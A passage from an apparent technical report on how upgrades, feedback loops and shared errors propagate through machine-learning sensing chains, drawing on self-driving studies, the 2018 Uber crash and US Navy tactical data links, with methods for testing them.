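Wu and colleagues' test system detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of side-by-side cameras. One model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the system can turn these estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which other models use to detect these objects. Wu and colleagues trained a baseline version of the disparity model to minimize errors in distance and a new version to minimize errors in disparity. The new version had a lower average error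 on the disparity test, at 1.21 instead of 1.28.

They then trained the car detectors separately on each version's output and measured their average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. One detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 and another's from 33.64 to 32.78. The scores fell because most cars were relatively far away, and the new version was less accurate beyond 40 meters, where its error rose from 1.12 to 1.20. Within 20 meters it was more accurate, with error falling from 1.32 to 1.21. A given disparity error also shifts a point at 40 meters four times as far as one at 20.

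For cars, the new version seems never to have been better, only to have scored higher on a test that was irrelevant to the car detector. This is a useful warning that a component's own test may count errors its users can ignore while missing ones that matter to them. The losses for cars are also small, at about one point, and the published tables give no margin of error.

The objection does not explain the pedestrian results. Wu and colleagues scored only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new disparity estimates were better, yet one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They attributed this to its training data, which included distant pedestrians whose points had become noisier. When they trained it on nearby pedestrians only, it scored 34.20 with the new disparity estimates and 30.53 with the old ones. But 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 it scored before any changes.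 A different pedestrian detector's score rose from 43.02 to 46.14 after both changes.

Wu and colleagues explain such results by splitting the later model's error, beyond the unavoidable minimum, into parts:

later model's excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error arises when the earlier model's output lacks information the task needs. Approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to use what it receives, and estimation error when it has too few examples to learn from. An upgrade can increase any of them. Retraining cannot restore information that the earlier model no longer supplies or help a later model that is too simple. An upgrade can also make results worse by changing errors in two earlier models that used to cancel each other out, which matters for cross-checks. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating each model's outputs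 to keep their distribution the same across versions, but did not test this.

The danger is much greater when nobody retrains the later component. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated self-driving car whose driving policy reads the internal numbers of a perception model. They trained the perception model twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values. The two versions mapped the scene almost equally well, scoring 0.586 and 0.593. But when Li and colleagues connected the second version to the policy trained on the first, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. Retraining the policy raised it to 99.12.

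This is an extreme case, because the internal numbers of a neural network have no agreed meaning, whereas a tracker usually receives positions in meters. The driving test also covered only one maneuver, a right turn into dense traffic. The result still matters for chains in which one trained model passes its internal numbers to another, as some combined detection and tracking designs might. In such chains, a new version may not be able to replace the old one, even if it has the same architecture, data and accuracy.

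Li and colleagues also found a faster repair. They left the policy unchanged and trained a small adapter to convert the new model's outputs into the old model's, which brought the score back to 98.51. After a change of sensors, training an adapter took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining. But the adapter is the kind of small second model that starts a correction cascade.

### How often a better component gives a worse result

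The disparity model example shows that upgrades can backfire. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) counted how often this happened. They ran the same object detector on low- and high-resolution versions of the same road images, passed both sets of detections to automatic braking and steering systems, and scored each decision against what was actually on the road.

The sharper image usually made no difference. In the largest braking test, it changed the outcome in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and made it worse in 46.9 percent of those. Across all settings, that share ranged from 34 to 62 percent. In a typical failure, the sharper image added a false detection and the car braked for it. Obviously poor settings did not explain the harm, which persisted when each resolution had its own confidence threshold. Requiring a detection to last three frames changed the harmful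 share by at most 6.8 percentage points.

An upgrade can still reduce total loss when it makes many individual decisions worse. On another set of road images, the sharper detector worsened 34 percent of the affected frames but removed 52 percent of the total braking loss, because the helpful changes were larger. Cong and Luong judged each frame alone, however. When they let 70 simulated drives continue, the single-frame result matched the final outcome in 57 percent of them, with a margin of error that included chance. The study is therefore good evidence that detector tests do not predict individual decisions, but weak evidence about what happens over a whole drive.

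The same study found 79 frames in which the sharper image affected two different driving systems. In 40 of them, it helped one system and harmed the other. A detector that feeds several systems may therefore have no upgrade that is better for all of them.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) repaired components by hand in a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it detects, a language model uses those words to write candidate captions without access to the photograph, and a ranking model picks the best caption. Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked people to judge the final captions.

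| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector's activities | 57.1% |
| Detector's objects | 69.1% |
| Detector's objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Ranking model's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help, partly because the language model could not build sensible sentences from the correct words. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Correcting the ranking model helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best place to start.

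The averages show less entanglement than these cases. The drop from 57.8 to 57.1 percent is seven captions in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The gains from correcting each component separately add up to 27.5 points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1, so overall the components behaved almost independently. An assessor who saw only those totals might conclude there was little entanglement, even though individual captions had gone from right to wrong.

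In some chains, improving one component does seem to improve the final result. *ModTrack* (2026) describes a system that tracks people with several cameras and passes positions and their uncertainties between separate components. When its developers replaced the detector's output with the correct boxes, tracking accuracy on one data set rose to 93.6 percent, level with systems trained as a single unit. They conclude that better detection directly improves tracking, with no change to the tracker. An interface with explicit units and uncertainties probably helps. But a real detector upgrade usually removes some errors and adds others, so substituting correct boxes is not a realistic test of one. In the 3-of-5 example, the added errors caused the trouble.

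Researchers have not settled how to stop errors from spreading. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on perception for self-driving cars, says modular systems make errors easier to trace, but finds that they still lack a practical way to keep errors from accumulating in real time. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* and cataloged 31 types of safety and security technical debt. Experiments on cars and captions now provide some of the measurements missing from the 2015 Google paper, but they do not give a rate that anyone could apply to a weapon's radar.

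### The 2018 Uber crash

Components can also interact badly when nobody has changed anything. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened. For most of that time, the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

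The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. The class suggested a goal, so the system normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. The earlier positions showed how the object had been moving. But the class kept changing, and each time it did, the system stopped using the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
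|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

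By the last line, the car could no longer steer around her. The system then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could not have prevented the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was going 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

The system reported no sensor or system failure. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's other cars of the same model were running the same software. The classifier revised its label as new data came in, and the path predictor followed its rule of discarding earlier positions when the label changed. This rule would have mattered little with a steady label, and keeping the earlier positions would have reduced the harm from an unsteady one. Scoring the classifier frame by frame would have counted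 some wrong labels, but not the effect of each label change on the predicted path.

Other factors besides this interaction contributed to the death. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even when the system kept a label long enough to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also criticized Uber's safety culture and Uber's decision to deactivate the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

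Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It then replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version, which correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the newer version contained many other changes, including the removal of the one-second delay, the replay does not show how much the discarded positions had mattered. To find out, Uber would have had to change only that rule in the old software and replay the same data.

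### Frozen software and shifting inputs

The crash shows why freezing the software is only a partial defense. A freeze prevents the entanglement that appears when someone replaces a component and the others still suit the old one. But entanglement can still appear in a frozen chain when new inputs change how one component behaves, which then affects the components after it.

In the 3-of-5 example, the rate of false tracks can also increase without a new detector. Suppose the old one produces false detections with probability 0.02 over calm water and 0.04 over rough water. False tracks then become almost eight times as common when the wind rises, with no change to the software. A rule that suited the weather in which the engineers chose it may therefore not suit other weather.

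To find entanglement between versions, the assessor runs each version of the chain on the same recordings. To find it in a frozen chain, the assessor uses recordings that vary in weather, terrain, traffic and sensor condition. These should include objects that do not fit any class well, such as a person pushing a bicycle. The assessor should also count how often each track changes its label and check whether tracks with many changes have worse position or identity errors. That count would have drawn attention to the behavior of Uber's system before any accident.

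### Swapping one component and rerunning the chain

For a proposed upgrade, the basic test is simple:

1. Collect sensor recordings with known correct answers, covering the conditions in which crews will use the chain.
2. Run the old chain on all of them, and save what passes between components as well as the final tracks.
3. Replace one component, leave everything else alone, and run the whole chain again.
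4. Retune or retrain the components that depend on the new one, and run the chain a third time.
5. Compare the runs object by object and condition by condition.

If the chain gets worse after the swap but recovers after retraining, the later components had been tuned to the old version. If it stays worse, the new component may not be passing on information they need, as happened with the disparity model and distant cars. The saved intermediate outputs help locate the problem. An assessor can also replace one component's output with the correct answers, as Nushi and colleagues and the ModTrack team did, and see how much of the final error disappears.

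Swapping components one at a time will miss some interactions. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for spotting fake medical images that proposed and tested changes to itself. In one round it accepted seven changes that were each safe alone but together reversed the balance between its two kinds of error. The system then recognized 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, and ten more rounds did not fix the problem. The assessor should therefore also test the exact combination that will go into service. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five components with an old and a new version each already allow 32 chains. A workable compromise is to test each change alone and then the full release, and to try partial combinations only if the release does worse than the separate results suggest.

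The comparison by condition is essential because an average can hide a serious loss. In this invented result, the upgrade looks like a success until one separates out the rain:

| Condition | Objects | Old chain correct | New chain correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 800 | 720 (90%) | 776 (97%) |
| Heavy rain | 200 | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 926 (92.6%) |

Sculley and colleagues also recommend measuring results slice by slice. Choosing the slices is difficult because nobody can list every condition in advance, but the dependency map can help. If it shows that a tracker uses a different rule over water, for example, results over water need to be measured separately.

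Comparing the old and new models object by object catches losses that even a good set of conditions would average out. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an object that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that these flips can disrupt later processing even when the new model is better on average. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates that change overall accuracy by the same amount, although one introduces new errors in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 3 out of 10. For a weapon's crew, the second update would be worse than its accuracy suggests, because experience with the old version would not have prepared them for the new mistakes.

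Developers of self-driving systems already do something similar. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) combined difficult cases with a set of "regression routes", used to check that changes had not damaged performance. A fixed set makes versions easy to compare, but developers may gradually tune the system to it, so an assessor of a sensing chain should keep some recordings that the developers never see.

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 12,900 empty places becomes a false track, a tester would need nearly 39,000 independent trials with no false tracks. Thousands of frames of the same hillside do not count as independent trials, because they mostly repeat one result. The tester would need that many trials for every condition in which the claim has to hold, and few programs are likely to have them. When a program has too few trials, it would be more honest to state the limit that its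 data do support.

In many radars, the tracker helps decide where the antenna points next, so a recording contains only the echoes received where the old chain pointed it. A new tracker might have pointed it elsewhere, and replaying recordings cannot supply the echoes it would have received, however many recordings there are. Testing that part of the new tracker's behavior requires a live trial or a simulation that responds to the chain's pointing decisions.

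## Tracing feedback through fusion, the battlefield and training data

A tracker that steers the antenna affects its own future input, so it is part of a feedback loop. Most such loops are useful. Without this one, a radar would spend as much time on empty sky as on an approaching aircraft. A loop becomes dangerous when a component treats returning information as new evidence. This can happen inside one chain in a fraction of a second, across a network of ships in a minute, or through training data over several months.

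### Loops inside a running chain

Suppose one in ten tracks of a certain kind is a threat, so the odds are 1 to 9. A classifier then examines a blurred image that a threat is three times as likely to produce as a non-threat is. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio. The new odds are 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25.

The chain stores 0.25 with the track. By the next scan no new image has arrived, but the classifier scores the old one again, with the stored 0.25 as its starting point. This is double counting, and it continues for as long as the loop runs:

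| Times the chain counts the image | Odds of a threat | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | 0.96 |

The chain still has only one blurred image. An engineer who inspects the components separately will find no fault, because the classifier combines its two inputs correctly and the tracker stores the latest result as it should. The same loop can also hide a threat. If the image were three times as likely to come from a harmless aircraft, counting it once would lower the probability to 0.036, and counting it three times would lower it to 0.004.

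A track can also change how the detector works, because designers may lower the detection threshold near the track's predicted position to pick up echoes the detector would otherwise discard. Suppose the normal threshold catches 60 percent of real aircraft and gives a false detection at 2 percent of empty places. A detection is then 30 times more likely where there is an aircraft than where there is none. With the lowered threshold, the figures are 80 and 20 percent, so a detection is only 4 times more likely. For a doubtful track with odds of 1 to 9, a detection at the lowered threshold should raise the probability of a real aircraft from 0.10 to 0.31. A tracker that still uses the ratio of 30 will raise it to 0.77.

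The lowered threshold also keeps false tracks alive. A false track causes the threshold to drop, which lets through more noise, and the tracker then counts that noise as confirmation of the track. If the tracker drops a new track after three scans without a detection, a false track has a 6 percent chance of surviving those scans at the normal threshold and a 49 percent chance at the lowered one.

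Extra looks have a similar effect. In the earlier example, where false detections occurred at 4 percent, a rule requiring 3 detections in 5 looks falsely confirmed a target in about 1 of every 1,660 empty places. Suppose the radar looked every two seconds, so the engineers wrote the rule as "3 detections in ten seconds". If the radar then looks twice as often at anything suspicious, it gets 10 looks in that time instead of 5, and the rule falsely confirms a target in about 1 of every 160 empty places.

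To find such loops, the assessor can run the same recording twice, first with the chain as built and then with the feedback disconnected, which keeps the threshold fixed and starts the classifier from the same odds each time. Some of the tracks that appear only in the first run will be faint aircraft that the loop is meant to find, and the others will be tracks that the loop created. The assessor needs to know the true positions of the aircraft to tell them apart. On a test bench, the assessor can also start an artificial track at an empty place and measure how long it survives, or stop supplying new images while the chain keeps running. Without new images, the probability of a threat should stay level or drift back toward its starting value as the information ages, and if it rises, the chain is counting old evidence again.

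### Reports that return through a network

The information that returns across a network is usually a position with a stated uncertainty. Engineers express that uncertainty as a variance, the average squared error. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the standard rule for fusing independent estimates, in which the reciprocal of the fused variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the individual variances.

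Suppose a ship tracks a distant aircraft with a variance of 4 square kilometers, so its typical error is 2 kilometers. It sends the track to three other ships, and each sends it back as its own. The first ship now has four reports and fuses them as if they were independent. It adds the reciprocals of the four variances, which are 1/4 each, and gets 1, so the fused variance is 1 square kilometer and the stated typical error is 1 kilometer. The true typical error is still 2 kilometers, because all four reports contain the same mistake. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the fusion of tracks from separate trackers among the cases where engineers often do not know how the errors are related, and warns that treating them as independent gives overconfident results.

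This can happen without a loop, for instance when one report reaches a ship by two routes. In a loop, though, the ship may send out the fused track and receive it again, and the stated variance keeps shrinking.

False precision then causes errors in the tracker, which decides whether a detection belongs to a track by drawing a gate around the predicted position. Suppose the gate extends three standard deviations in each direction, where the standard deviation is the square root of the track's variance plus the detection's. A second, more accurate radar now detects the aircraft with a typical error of 0.5 kilometers, a variance of 0.25. In one dimension, with normally distributed errors, the results are as follows:

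| Reports fused as independent | Stated variance | Gate | True detections outside the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 4 | ±6.2 km | about 1 in 370 |
| Original and 3 copies | 1 | ±3.4 km | about 1 in 10 |
| Original and 9 copies | 0.4 | ±2.4 km | about 1 in 4 |

A true detection outside the gate matches no existing track, so the tracker may use it to start a new one. The crew then sees two aircraft where there is one. The old track may keep a "friendly" label from an earlier IFF reply, while the new track has a more accurate position but starts as unknown.

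Detections inside the gate also get too little weight. The tracker should move the original track 94 percent of the way toward the new detection, but it moves it only 80 percent with three copies and 62 percent with nine.

An assessor can look for false precision in a trial where satellite navigation on the test aircraft gives their true positions. For each track, the assessor divides the squared error by the stated variance. The average should be close to 1, but in the example with three copies it would be 4. With 50 independent aircraft and accurate variances, the average would usually fall between about 0.6 and 1.4. A badly calibrated radar or an error shared by two sensors could also raise the average, so a high value does not prove that a loop exists.

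### Fusing reports whose origins are unknown

One remedy is to record which sensor readings went into each track and remove any shared ones before fusing. This works well in a network shaped like a tree, where each report can take only one route, but it takes a lot of resources when ships can exchange tracks in any direction. A central computer that received every detection could also fuse them correctly. However, *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) points out that this computer would be a single critical point of failure, which matters for a fleet that expects to lose ships or links.

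Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, avoids the need for such records. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the fused variance *P* and estimate *x* are

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* [*ω* *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *x*₂/*P*₂]

Here *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to minimize *P*. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates uses the same formulas with both weights set to 1. For positions in two or three dimensions, each variance becomes a covariance matrix, which also describes how errors in different directions are related, and each reciprocal becomes a matrix inverse.

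The method is safe because its weights add up to 1. If the two errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the fused error is *P* times a weighted average of *e*₁/*P*₁ and *e*₂/*P*₂. These two terms have variances 1/*P*₁ and 1/*P*₂. However the errors are related, the variance of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the variances, which here equals 1/*P*. Multiplying by *P*² shows that the fused error's variance is at most *P*, so the stated uncertainty is never too small.

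With a returned copy, both variances are 4, and covariance intersection gives a fused variance of 4 whatever the weight. This is correct, and further copies do not change it. If the second report really is independent, the best possible variance is 2, but covariance intersection still gives 4. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same comparison for two estimates that each have a variance of 1, where ordinary fusion gives one half and covariance intersection gives 1. It calls the gap "the price of not knowing the correlation" and presents it as a reason to measure the correlation where possible.

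In one dimension, covariance intersection gains nothing from a second report, even when the variances differ. As Forsling and colleagues show, fusing estimates with variances of 1 and 4 means keeping the first and discarding the second. The fused variance is 1, whereas ordinary fusion of independent reports would give 0.8. The method does better when two sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 from east to west and 100 from north to south, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 2 in each direction. Fusion of independent reports would give about 1, but both results are far below the 100 that each radar has in its weaker direction.

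Forsling and colleagues state that the guarantee also requires that neither original variance be smaller than the true one. If a neighboring ship has counted the same data more than once and sends a variance of 1 for a track whose true variance is 4, covariance intersection will favor that track over an equally accurate one with a correct variance. One ship with an older fusion program could therefore spread false precision to ships that use the safer method.

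Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter safe bound than covariance intersection when fusing two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. This does not necessarily hold for three or more estimates, so a network that fuses many tracks at once may be able to get a tighter bound.

A track also includes an identity, and a related method combines identity estimates by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, again with weights that add up to 1. Two reports that each give a threat a probability of 0.25 then combine to 0.25, however many times they circulate. As with positions, the result is the same even when the reports are independent, so the chain loses the benefit of real agreement.

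### Who may report a track

Older tactical data links reduce double counting with a simpler rule that one unit at a time should report each aircraft. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US military guide to Link 16, explains how units decide which one reports. On Link 11, each track carries a quality number from 0 to 7, which depends on the sensor's accuracy, the time since its last update, the target's speed and how well the reporting unit knows its own position. This number determines which unit is responsible for reporting the track. Link 16 uses a finer scale from 0 to 15.

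The rule works only if units recognize when they are tracking the same aircraft. If a ship fails to match a remote track with its own, it may report a second track for the same aircraft. False precision makes such failures more likely because it narrows the gates used for matching. It can also give a ship a higher quality number than its data justify, and therefore the right to report. The US Navy knew of this danger. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) reproduces a requirement to check that a ship does not artificially raise or lower track quality, so that the gates stay accurate.

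Joining two links creates another possible route for a report to return to its source. A ship called a data forwarder translates tracks between Link 11 and Link 16. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, the forwarder must match tracks from the two links to avoid forwarding one that the other link already carries. It is also the only unit active on both links. A second forwarder could send the first one's tracks back to the link they came from.

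Such rules can also remove real information. The forwarding rule treats any unit that broadcasts its own position on Link 16 as one that also shares its tracks there. If an aircraft used Link 16 only for air control and sent its tracks over Link 11, the forwarder would leave those tracks out, and units on Link 16 would not receive them. The translation loses information too. On ships with the older combat system, the operator could not find out which link a message had come from, and so could not recognize a returned report by its source.

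The clearest public sign of a feedback loop in weapon sensing is a requirement, listed by Foster and colleagues, for testers to verify that a "CEC/LINK ID feedback loop design issue" does not prevent proper management of identities. CEC, or Cooperative Engagement Capability, is a network through which ships share radar measurements. They also exchange tracks over the ordinary links, so an identity could leave on one network and return on the other. The entry is good evidence that Navy engineers knew of a loop in a real system, but it does not describe the loop's mechanism, any harm it caused, or how often it misled anyone.

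Another requirement on the list may help with such loops. After an order to change a track's data, the combat system must refuse any further identity change for 30 seconds. This would stop a report carrying the old identity from undoing the correction, unless the report took longer than 30 seconds to return.

### Trained components in fusion

A neural network trained to fuse tracks lacks the guarantee of covariance intersection. It can learn to output a position and a variance that fit its training examples. If those examples contained only independent reports, training would not have taught the network to allow for copied reports. Even if they included copies, good average results on a test set would not prove that the network handles every correlation correctly.

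Engineers can keep the proof valid by having the network choose only *ω* while ordinary code applies the two formulas. The guarantee then holds for any value from 0 to 1, provided that the choice does not depend on the errors. A network that compares the two positions before choosing might give more weight to the one with the larger error, and the proof would then fail. Giving the network only the variances and other facts unrelated to the errors, such as the type of sensor, is safer. If trained detectors supply the variances, the assessor also has to check that they are large enough.

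An assessor can test any fusion component, trained or not, with little effort by feeding it the same report twice under different source names. If the report has a variance of 4, ordinary fusion will output a variance of 2, while covariance intersection will still output 4. Real copies may come back late, rounded or translated into another format, so the assessor should repeat the test with such changes. A network could easily learn to recognize exact duplicates and still count a copy that is ten seconds old as new evidence.

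### Marking a report and cutting a link

Testing one fusion component does not reveal the routes feedback takes between ships. To find them, the assessor can enter a marked false track at one unit and see whether it returns as a new track. This test should run on a closed network, since a crew at sea might act on the false track. The Navy's Distributed Engineering Plant, as Foster and colleagues described it in 2009, had most of what the test needs. It connected real combat systems at sites across the United States, typically four or five at a time, and fed them all the same scripted scenario through simulated radar inputs. The sites exchanged data over simulated links, and the plant recorded how each system responded.

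Foster and colleagues also suggested adding a few special tracks to the standard scenario to suit particular tests, and a marked track could be one of these. A text label may not survive translation between links, so the track also needs a path that nothing else in the scenario follows. The assessor then checks the recordings to see whether the first unit receives the track under another number or source, whether the track's stated variance shrinks, and whether any unit shows two tracks.

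Withdrawing the marked track can also reveal a feedback loop. Suppose each ship deletes a remote track 60 seconds after its last update. Once the original source stops sending updates, every copy should soon disappear. But if two ships are passing the track back and forth, each receives an update before its 60 seconds are over, so the track stays on their displays even though no sensor is supplying data for it.

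The assessor can also cut a link and see how the stated variance changes. It will rise whether the link carried independent evidence or a copy, so the assessor has to compare it with the actual error. In this table, a ship's own radar has a variance of 4, and the link supplies either an equally good independent report or a copy of the ship's own report.

| What the link supplies | Fusion method | Stated variance, link on | Actual variance, link on | Both variances, link cut |
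|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent report | Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy | Ordinary | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent report | Covariance intersection, equal weights | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy | Covariance intersection, equal weights | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second row shows double counting. Cutting the link costs the ship confidence but no accuracy, so the link had added nothing.

The Navy planned a similar comparison after earlier tests found faults in how the E-2C, a radar aircraft, reported tracks. Foster and colleagues describe test cases in which the E-2C is "data silent", meaning it stays on the network but sends no data. Analysts would compare the shared air picture from these cases with the picture from a case where the aircraft transmits. The aim was to find the cause of the faults, which may not have involved a feedback loop.

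These tests depend on knowing what is connected. When the Navy's certification staff saw clearer diagrams of the planned networks, they noticed two mistakes in the test configuration that everyone had missed. A test with the wrong links could easily miss a loop that exists at sea or find one that does not. The plant was also poorly suited to finding loops that run through antenna pointing, voice reports or the movements of other aircraft, because its scripted radar inputs could not respond to what the combat systems did and operators had little part in the tests.

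### Loops through the world

Two systems can also influence each other without exchanging any data, like the trading models of two investment companies. Sculley and colleagues warn that a bug or an improvement in one model could affect the other.

In weapon sensing, the connection could be a radar signal. Imagine two air-defense units from different countries with no data link between them. Each treats stronger radar activity by the other as a possible sign of attack and increases its own. Suppose unit A raises its activity by *a* for every unit of increase it senses from B, and B responds to A by *b*. A small disturbance of size 1 at A, perhaps from a flock of birds, then goes around the loop repeatedly, and A's activity rises in total by

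1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*)

as long as *ab* is less than 1. If both responses are 0.9, the disturbance grows to about 5.3 times its original size and stops there. If an upgrade raises A's response to 1.2, the product becomes 1.08 and the activity keeps growing until it reaches some limit. The developers of A may have tested the upgrade thoroughly and found it better at detecting real attacks. They could not have calculated the product, because they did not know B's response.

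This example is invented, and real units would have delays, thresholds and people involved in decisions. A feedback loop also requires a disturbance to affect its own source. Overlapping Patriot radars reportedly produced false tracks in 2003, but that alone would not show that the false tracks then affected the radars that produced them.

A dependency map built only from messages and files will miss these loops. The assessor can also list each system's physical effects as outputs, including its radio emissions, its movements and pilots' reactions to it. For example, a fighter sent to inspect an unidentified airliner may cause the airliner to turn, and a classifier may then label the turn hostile.

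An assessor can test whether one friendly system affects another by switching the first system's emissions on and off at random times and checking whether the second system's detections or labels change. The random timing separates the effect from changes in weather or traffic. To establish a loop, the assessor must also test whether the second system affects the first. An opponent's system is not available for such trials, so the assessor can only guess how it responds.

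### Finds that become training labels

The slowest loops run through training data. Commanders choose where to send sensors, analysts label what the sensors find there, and those labels train the model that helps decide where to send the sensors next. Sculley and colleagues note that loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when engineers seldom update the model.

A small example shows how this can distort the data. Two areas each contain ten vehicles that a drone would find on any day it visited. Early flights happen to record 6 vehicles in the north and 4 in the south. If a planning model then sends the drone each day to the area with more recorded finds, the drone always goes to the north. After ten days the records show 106 finds in the north and 4 in the south. A model trained on these records would estimate that 96 percent of the vehicles are in the north, when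 the true figure is half.

Dividing the flights in proportion to past finds is less extreme but does not solve the problem. Suppose the records start with six vehicles found in the north and four in the south, and there are ten short flights a day that each find one vehicle. Six flights go north and four go south each day, so after ten days the totals are 66 and 44. The records are 11 times as large but contain the same proportional error.

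*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this process mathematically by modeling crime records as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each neighborhood. The color drawn determines where police go, and each crime they discover there adds another ball of that color. Even a modest difference in crime rates eventually sends nearly all patrols to one neighborhood. Reports from residents slow the process but do not stop it. The remedy is to correct each discovery for how likely the police were to be in that neighborhood.

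For the drone, the corresponding correction is to record flights as well as finds. Ten flights north found 100 vehicles, or 10 per flight. No flights went south in that period, so the rate there is unknown, not necessarily low, and the correction can't fill that gap. Sculley and colleagues suggest some randomization, or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. A commander could send one flight in ten to an area chosen at random. These flights will usually find less, and a commander may reasonably refuse to fly them during a battle.

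Labels can also depend on the model's own output. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 800 right. Analysts see its labels before deciding, correct half of the mistakes and accept the rest. If engineers then score the classifier against the analysts' labels, it appears to be 90 percent accurate. If the analysts correct only a quarter of the mistakes, it appears to be 95 percent accurate. Less careful checking makes the classifier look better, and the next version is trained on the uncorrected mistakes. *Hidden Feedback Loops in Machine Learning Systems* (Anton Khritankov, 2021) simulates a related loop in which users of a house-price prediction system partly follow its predictions, and the resulting prices become new training data.

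Similar loops exist in public services. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Clinics use the predictions to decide whom to contact, the contact changes what happens to those patients, and the results train the next model. The paper describes a similar sequence in a Mexican system for targeting social services. De Unánue and Sobrino object to calling such loops technical debt, because debt implies that a team could pay it off, and they consider feedback part of any model that people act on. This is largely right for sensors too, since a useful detector will affect where people look, but an armed force can still choose whether to record its flights and how its analysts assign labels.

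No one seems to have published a measurement of a training-data loop in a weapon. The reasons to expect one come from mathematics, simulation and civilian systems, along with the CSIS finding that military models need constant retraining. A weapon's classifications may also be harder to check than a clinic's predictions, because a clinic eventually learns whether a patient returned, while a strike can destroy the evidence of what the target was. If the record then lists the object as an enemy vehicle because someone decided to strike it, the original classification serves as the evidence that it was correct.

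An assessor can check for this by asking, for each training label, who or what chose the location, whether the analyst saw the model's suggestion first, and what evidence confirmed the label. A label supported only by an earlier output of the same chain should not count as a correct answer. The assessor can then have analysts label a random sample without seeing any suggestions, including footage in which the detector found nothing. If the classifier scores 95 percent against the ordinary labels and 80 percent against the labels made without suggestions, the difference is an estimate of how much the model's output influenced the ordinary labels.

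## Testing whether cross-checks fail independently

An analyst who sees a model's label before choosing one is a weak cross-check, because the analyst starts from the answer that needs checking. Other checks in a sensing chain can depend on the component they check in less obvious ways. Two radars may share a clock, and two classifiers may have learned from the same faulty labels. If the shared clock or labels cause the same error in both components, their agreement will make the crew trust the wrong answer more than if a single component had given it. The assessor therefore has to find out whether the checks fail on the same aircraft, as well as how often each one fails.

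### What each check shares with the component it checks

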